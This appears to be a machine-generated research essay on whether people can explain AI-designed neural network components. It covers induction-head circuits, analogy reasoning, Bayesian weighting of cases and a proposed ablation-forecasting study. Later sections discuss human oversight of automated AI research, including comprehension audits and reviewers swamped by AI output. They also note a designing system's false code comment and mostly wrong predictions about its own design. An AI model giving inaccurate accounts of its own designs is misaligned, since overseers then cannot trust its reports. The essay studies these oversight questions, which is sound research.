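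This shows which part of the gated layer matters, but not why language models need such products. SwiGLU and GEGLU still improved results on every kind of task in Narang and colleagues' shared codebase, and by 2026 SwiGLU was part of the standard transformer that Zhao and colleagues tried to beat. A person designed the gated layers and a search found Primer's convolution, yet the convolution is now better explained. Who or what designed a component is therefore a poor guide to how well people can explain it.

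### Weights that nobody wrote

Knowing a component's design is not enough to know what a trained model does with it. Each layer of Allen-Zhu's largest linear attention models has a memory of about a million numbers, far more than it needs to store five birth years. When the five sentences stating those years had nothing between them, the models recalled the right year at least 99% of the time. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the best model was right 68% of the time, while transformers of the same size were right more than 97% of the time. The design allows the memory to keep the birth years, but training had not produced weights that do so reliably.

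Researchers therefore have to study the weights separately, as they did with learned optimizers. In very small models, they can sometimes explain the weights almost completely. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training can change its weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the formation of an induction head.

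Researchers can't explain larger models as completely, but they can still trace single circuits, groups of parts that together do one job. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, did this in hybrids, which combine ordinary attention with recurrent or short-range layers. They disrupted the step that carries "Anna" to the position of "Oslo" and measured how much the right answer's lead over a wrong one fell. Then they restored only the original key at the position of "Oslo".

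In Qwen3.5-4B, a publicly released model with 4 billion weights, the disruption cut the lead by 1.44, and restoring the key recovered 1.42 of that, or 98%. The share was 83% in a hybrid with 318 million weights, where the calculation combined two layers. In the smaller ones, it was between 98% and 100%. These percentages measure how well one explanation covers one kind of lookup, not how much of each model people understand.

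Olsson and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2022. For small models without feed-forward layers, they had strong causal evidence that induction heads provide most of the ability to learn from earlier text. For large models, their evidence was mainly that induction heads and this ability appear at the same time during training.

### The same job in different circuits

An explanation found in one architecture often applies to others, but rarely unchanged. The table compares how different designs connect a token with the one before it:

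| Design | How the circuit works |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | An early attention head carries the information, and a later head finds and copies the answer |
| Transformer with compressed keys and values | Much the same, but with all the induction heads in one layer |
| Masked diffusion model | Some heads match the previous token and others the next one |
| Hybrid with recurrent layers | A recurrent layer prepares the key for a later attention layer |
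| Based | A short convolution does the carrying, and linear attention the lookup |
| Mamba | A short convolution and the lookup work within a single layer |

*Through the Bottleneck* (2026), which covers the second case, classifies all 192 attention heads of one model and finds five induction heads, all in layer 12. The suggested reason, still a hypothesis, is that keys and values come from the same compressed numbers.

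Masked diffusion models fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so matching on the next token makes sense for them. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines six such models. In one representative head, attending to a token made that token the model's top choice for only about one in five words in the vocabulary. So "finds the token and copies it" is a good summary of what this head tends to do, but not an exact description.

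Mamba differs more. Arora and colleagues damaged the information about a key and then restored it at different positions in the model. Restoring it at the value's position repaired the answer in transformers and in Based, a human design that alternates convolutions with linear attention. In Mamba, the information had to be restored at the final query instead. Mamba's convolution moved the key's information, but the information reached the value's position, as it does in a transformer, in only one of the trained Mamba models. Mamba's best score on the task was about 90%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

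Even models with the same design can use different circuits. In a small hybrid, Cheng and colleagues varied how long the recurrent layer kept information. When it kept information strongly, the model recalled answers well but mostly read them directly from the recurrent memory and made little use of the two-step circuit. At an intermediate setting, nobody could have predicted from the code which circuit a given run would form. Results varied widely between seeds, apparently because some runs formed the two-step circuit and others began to shift towards the memory.

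Parts with the same design can also end up with different roles after training. Gated DeltaNet, like Primer, applies convolutions to queries, keys and values. Cheng and colleagues found that removing earlier tokens from the value convolutions of trained hybrids barely changed recall, while removing them from the query convolutions destroyed it.

### What carries over from the design

A component's code is as readable in a large model as in a small one, but it describes a smaller share of what the model contains. Its effects remain partly predictable. People can still calculate how a delta-rule update changes the memory if they know the key and value, but these now depend on billions of learned weights. Small tests give a fair idea of whether a change will improve performance, but a poor idea of how much it will help or how it will interact with other changes.

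Explanations are the least reliable, because each one compares a component with the alternatives in a particular network. The explanation of the convolution still applied in new designs because it identifies a need, reaching the previous token, that researchers can look for in any model. The usual explanation of the delta rule applied less well once another component could meet much of the same need. Neither kind of explanation covers the trained weights, which people have to investigate again in each model.

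Human-designed networks have the same gap. People designed Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and the transformer, but researchers still had to run experiments to learn how trained versions look up a word. Familiarity makes those experiments easier. Researchers already knew what an induction head looks like in a transformer, whereas Arora and colleagues had to switch to a separate implementation of Mamba to intervene inside its layers. A newly invented component would start without such tools, whether a person or an AI designed it.

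## How far does the record support predictions about future architectures?

As AI systems take over more of the design work, their designs could become easier or harder to understand. People cite the same set of discovered algorithms as evidence for both outcomes.

### Two arguments from one record

The hopeful argument is:

- People came to understand the algorithms that search systems discovered.
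- AI-designed neural components resemble those algorithms in the ways that made them understandable.
- So people will also come to understand AI-designed components and the architectures that contain them.

The pessimistic argument is:

- Discovered algorithms were legible only because they were small and had exact checks.
- Future architectures will be large and will have only noisy scores.
- So people will not understand them.

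People can understand the discovered algorithms in the sense that they can read them, but AlphaTensor's table and FunSearch's c14 packing rule have not been explained. The hopeful argument therefore shows at best that people will be able to read AI-designed components. The components designed so far are already direct evidence of this, except where the search returned weights.

The word "only" in the pessimistic argument is too strong. People could largely explain FunSearch's c12 packing rule and AlphaEvolve's early probe for Gemini, although both were selected using noisy scores. People also explained the 13-page proof of the 9/4 bound, but they did not explain AlphaTensor's table, which is shorter and was checked exactly. Small size and exact checks make an algorithm easier to explain, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient.

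Future architectures will probably have noisy scores, as the pessimist argues, because nobody can test how well a network learns on every possible dataset. It is less clear that the designs will be large. Context-First DeltaNet changes one memory update in an existing layer, and AIRA-Compose's architectures are lists of familiar layers. But long searches tend to produce long programs.

### Which similarities count

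The hopeful argument also depends on neural components resembling discovered algorithms in the right ways, which counting shared features cannot establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates the problem with swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect line segments of equal length to do so.

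The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Paul Bartha's two conditions for a good analogy. First, in the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the feature being inferred. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it. For example, a square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. Someone who suspects that a cube similarly has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area should check whether everything used in the proof for rectangles has a counterpart in three dimensions.

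AlphaDev's sort has a short explanation because the correct output is agreed on, so two cases cover every possibility. A new attention layer has no such fixed output, since its role depends on what the other layers learn. The analogy therefore fails for explaining the layer, though it still holds for reading its code. According to Bartha, even a good analogy only makes a conclusion plausible enough to investigate and does not give it a probability.

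Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel about the same problem in biology and social science. Steel's main example is aflatoxins. They cause cancer in rats, but studies did not find that they cause it in mice. Feeding them to people would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process the poison to find out which animal is the better guide to humans. The early steps are similar, but mice then detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing every step in humans.

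Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. *Models and mechanisms* presents it as a way to extrapolate between two cases that differ in relevant respects when little is known about one of them. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) finds it similar in spirit to older accounts of analogy, but more detailed.

The same method can compare how people reach an explanation:

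| Step | AlphaDev's sort | Vehicle routing programs | Neural components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the code | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Find the parts that matter | Remove a part and try every ordering | Remove a part and repeat many noisy runs | Remove a part and retrain with several seeds |
| Say why they help | Use the definition of sorting | Study the delivery problems and the other rules | Study what the rest of the network learns |

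Small AI-discovered algorithms and AI-designed neural components begin to differ when people try to find out which parts matter. The vehicle routing programs are therefore a better model for neural components than AlphaDev's sort is. Experts could read those programs but could not fully explain them.

Predictions about future architectures still face what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. People need to know a lot about the new case to judge whether the familiar one is a good model for it, and if they know that much, they may no longer need the model. Researchers can study today's neural components directly instead of relying on the analogy with small algorithms, but they can't do this for architectures that don't exist yet.

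### Gaps in the record

The table lists the main cases, with the grade of legibility that the evidence supports:

| Case | Size | Check | Form | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev's three-element sort | 17 instructions | Exact | Code | Explained |
| AlphaTensor's 4×4 scheme modulo 2 | 2,256 coefficients | Exact | Table | Readable |
| AlphaEvolve's hypercube program | One program | Exact | Code | Explained |
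| Upper bound of 9/4 | 13 pages | Exact | Proof | Explained |
| Lower bound of 9/4 | 111 pages | Exact | Proof | Not yet explained |
| FunSearch's c12 | 11 conditions | Score | Code | Largely explained |
| FunSearch's c14 | A few lines | Score | Code | Readable |
| Google's data centre rule | One formula | Score | Formula | Readable, predictable |
| Vehicle routing programs | Small C++ programs | Score | Code | Readable, partly explained |
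| Lion | Three formulas | Score | Formula | Partly explained |
| Primer's convolution | One formula | Score | Formula | Largely explained |
| GELU-Sinc | One formula | Score | Formula | Readable, with a predictable shape |
| AlphaEvolve's early probe | One small classifier | Score | Code | Largely explained |
| ASI-Arch's finalists | One layer each | Score | Code | Readable, partly predictable |
| Context-First DeltaNet | One changed update | Score | Code | Readable, partly explained |
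| DiscoRL | One trained network | Score | Weights | Not readable |

None of the neural components can be checked exactly. If they are harder to explain than AlphaDev's sort, the reason could be the noisy score or the surrounding network, and we can't tell which from the neural cases alone. The packing and routing programs help separate the two explanations because they have noisy scores but no learned weights.

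The most important gap is that the table has no large, publicly documented AI-designed architecture in production use. AlphaDev's sort and Google's data centre rule are in everyday use, but both are tiny. The ASI-Arch and Context-First DeltaNet projects each changed only one type of layer, in fairly small models.

AI laboratories may already have filled this gap in private. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. Some of that work may have changed architectures, but outsiders can't inspect the results.

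### Why AlphaDev is weak evidence

A success counts for little if people on both sides expected it. Suppose an optimist thinks that people can nearly always explain short programs, while a sceptic thinks that they usually need an exact check as well. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a new result on the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the optimist is right ÷ probability of the result if the sceptic is right)

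Under both hypotheses, the probability that people would understand a sorting routine of 17 instructions is high, say 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so AlphaDev's sort leaves the odds unchanged, as would ten more results like it.

The c14 rule is different because it is short but hard to understand and has only a noisy score. The optimist might have given a short rule with a noisy score a 0.1 chance of being hard to understand, and the sceptic 0.6, so the c14 rule shifts the odds sixfold towards the sceptic. The c12 rule is also short and has a noisy score, but it was understood. The same figures imply probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 for that outcome, so it shifts the odds back by a factor of 2.25.

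| Result | Optimist's probability | Sceptic's probability | Chance that the optimist is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 50% |
| AlphaDev's sort is legible | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| c14 is opaque | 0.1 | 0.6 | 14% |
| c12 is largely explained | 0.9 | 0.4 | 27% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and other reasonable choices would change the final figure. The calculation also treats c12 and c14 as independent, although both came from FunSearch. But AlphaDev's ratio stays close to 1 for any two people who expected a short, exactly checked routine to be legible.

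### How the cases came to light

Researchers are more likely to write about a discovery they can explain, so the record is not a random sample of what searches produce. This changes how much each case should count as evidence.

Suppose researchers publish every legible result but only one opaque result in five. Legible results will then make up 98% of published results if the optimist is right, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.02) = 0.98, and 77% if the sceptic is right. A published legible result therefore multiplies the odds in the optimist's favour by only 1.27 instead of 2.25, while a published opaque result multiplies the odds in the sceptic's favour by more than 10 instead of 6.

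Researchers' choices can affect legibility even when they report their failures, as Georgiev and colleagues did in their mathematical work with AlphaEvolve. When they wanted a general pattern, they asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would work for every problem size, and some of these programs led to new mathematics. They had it evolve search programs for every problem where they didn't need to interpret or generalise the construction, and they say people can't easily interpret these programs. Anyone who collects only the famous examples will therefore overestimate how legible a typical AlphaEvolve program is.

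Google and DeepMind systems produced 11 of the 16 cases in the table, and several of those systems favour short programs or start from human code. Another laboratory that used different settings might get less readable results.

Researchers have also often judged the interpretability of their own discoveries, as the FunSearch team did. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the team's work, and 91 of them mentioned bin packing. Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the evolved packing rules, and they found no earlier study of why the rules worked. Their study supported the team's claim of interpretability for c12 but not for c14.

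Independent study can also raise a grade, as it did for Lion. So some designs may look unexplained now only because no one has studied them yet.

### Reasons to expect designs to stay legible

Language models learned from human work and mostly reuse it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight unpublished machine learning problems. The models proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Another language model then searched the literature and classified 540 of the final solutions by originality. It found none with a new structural part. The weaker solutions mostly tuned a known recipe, while the stronger ones mostly combined known parts.

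Human experts did much the same on these problems. They tuned a known recipe in 20% of their solutions, combined known parts in 72% and modified a part in 8%. If AI systems keep working this way, people will recognise most of a new design, as they do with ASI-Arch's gates and routers.

But this evidence may not apply to later systems or bigger projects. Each attempt had at most 40 hours on one processor, which left little time to develop a new kind of component. Solutions with modified parts were rare until OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models may already be moving further from published designs.

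Searches that don't use language models can also find familiar-looking designs. *Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2020) describes a search that found simple, smooth functions that beat ReLU, along with others the paper calls unintuitive. Useful designs seem to include both kinds, so which kind a search finds depends partly on the criteria people set for it.

AI systems can also help people understand a discovery. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Deep Think then proved that it was correct and derived a formula for its size, and AlphaProof turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check. This worked because the construction had a property to prove, whereas a claim that a new neural network layer learns better than an old one usually needs experiments.

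Carlsmith gives a more general reason for optimism in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Much empirical research on keeping AI systems under control looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, where people have little to go on except their own thinking. Component design is mostly empirical, so his argument suggests that people will be able to tell whether a new component works, even without knowing why it works.

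### Reasons to expect the opposite

Unless people add a preference for simplicity, a benchmark score gives no credit for clarity.

So far, automated AI research has not led to methods that people can't follow. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine AI agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model and the strong model's best possible performance. The agents closed 97% of it after five more days. Anthropic could still interpret what the agents had done and why, but warns that later systems might produce an "alien science" that people struggle to verify. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises a similar possibility, that automated research could rely on new mathematics, but neither paper reports an observed case.

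The agents' best method brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic used its production training system to try the method on Claude Sonnet 4. In a follow-up on ten safety problems, Anthropic found methods that also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. People could understand the earlier method and still not know in advance whether it would work at a larger scale.

The way AI systems do research can also make their designs harder to explain. Jaffe and Sherburn read through the experiments and found that the strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, and it often put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing. Additions that seemed to help only by chance can then stay in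 the design, as may have happened in AlphaEvolve's probe search.

The designing system's own explanation may not help, as the false comment on GELU-Sinc and the mostly wrong predictions behind Context-First DeltaNet showed. Koo and colleagues report a more hopeful result from HypoExplore, which developed five separate families of image networks. Hypotheses from one family led to an improvement 65% of the time when applied to another family and 57% of the time when applied within their own. They conclude that the hypotheses capture general principles, but the similar rates are weak evidence of insight because most changes in that search helped anyway.

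Bodkin and colleagues make an argument that I find harder to answer, since it doesn't require any single design to be obscure.

They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI systems produce anything beyond an expert's understanding. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Even a design that an expert could explain in a week will stay unexplained if no expert has time to study it.

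One proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. They must thoroughly understand the system's architecture and code, but they don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. So even this proposal to enforce understanding doesn't require a full explanation of why a neural component works.

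The evidence for familiar designs is compatible with the worry about volume. AI systems could produce thousands of readable components from known parts, while people study only a few closely enough to explain them.

### Measuring prediction directly

Researchers could replace much of this argument with a measurement by having experts read a design and forecast its ablation results before seeing them. Studies of similar forecasts show that the task is difficult but not hopeless.

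In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked 25 experts which of two published research ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts voted on each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, about what chance would give. A language model trained on the results of earlier papers was right 64.4% of the time, but this amounts to only seven more pairs, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The experts read summaries of the ideas rather than code.

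In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) showed five language models code and asked them to forecast how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its forecasts accounted for only about half of the variation in the results and underestimated large effects. The three strongest models did worse when they were shown only the idea without the code, although most of these differences were within the margin of error. The study had no human forecasters.

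A study of legibility would need both human readers and a comparison with and without the code. It could work like this:

1. Researchers draw designs at random from everything in a search that beat a set score, so that nobody can pick the clearest ones. They add human-designed components and programs without learned weights, such as packing rules, of similar length.
2. People who did not work on the designs list changes to test, such as deleting a gate, reversing two updates or doubling a constant.
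3. One group of experts sees a short description and the original score. Another group also sees the code, and a further group sees the code and the designing system's explanation.
4. Every expert forecasts the direction and size of each effect.
5. Researchers train each changed version with several random seeds and compare the results with the forecasts.

The group without the code is necessary because people can do well by guessing what usually happens. In the vehicle routing programs, 20 of the 33 removals did no significant harm, so someone who had never seen the code could have been right 61% of the time by always predicting that outcome. The improvement from seeing the code measures how predictable the design is. A wrong explanation from the designing system could make the forecasts worse.

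The study also has to allow for noise that nobody could predict. Jaffe and Sherburn did this when they asked language models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. Simply repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale. They then ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. A fair measure of skill is therefore

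skill = (error of the simple guess − forecaster's error) ÷ (error of the simple guess − unavoidable error)

A forecaster with an error of 0.41 would have a skill of about 50%, which is roughly what the best models achieved.

The optimist should expect seeing the code to improve forecasts about as much for neural components as for packing rules, while the sceptic should expect a much smaller improvement. If seeing the code raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, researchers would need about 170 independent ablations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At nine seeds each, that is 1,530 training runs, fewer than the 1,773 small models ASI-Arch trained.

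Ablation forecasts mainly test whether a design is predictable. To test an explanation, the experts would also have to forecast when a component's advantage disappears, for instance on longer texts, in a larger model, or next to a layer that already does the same job.
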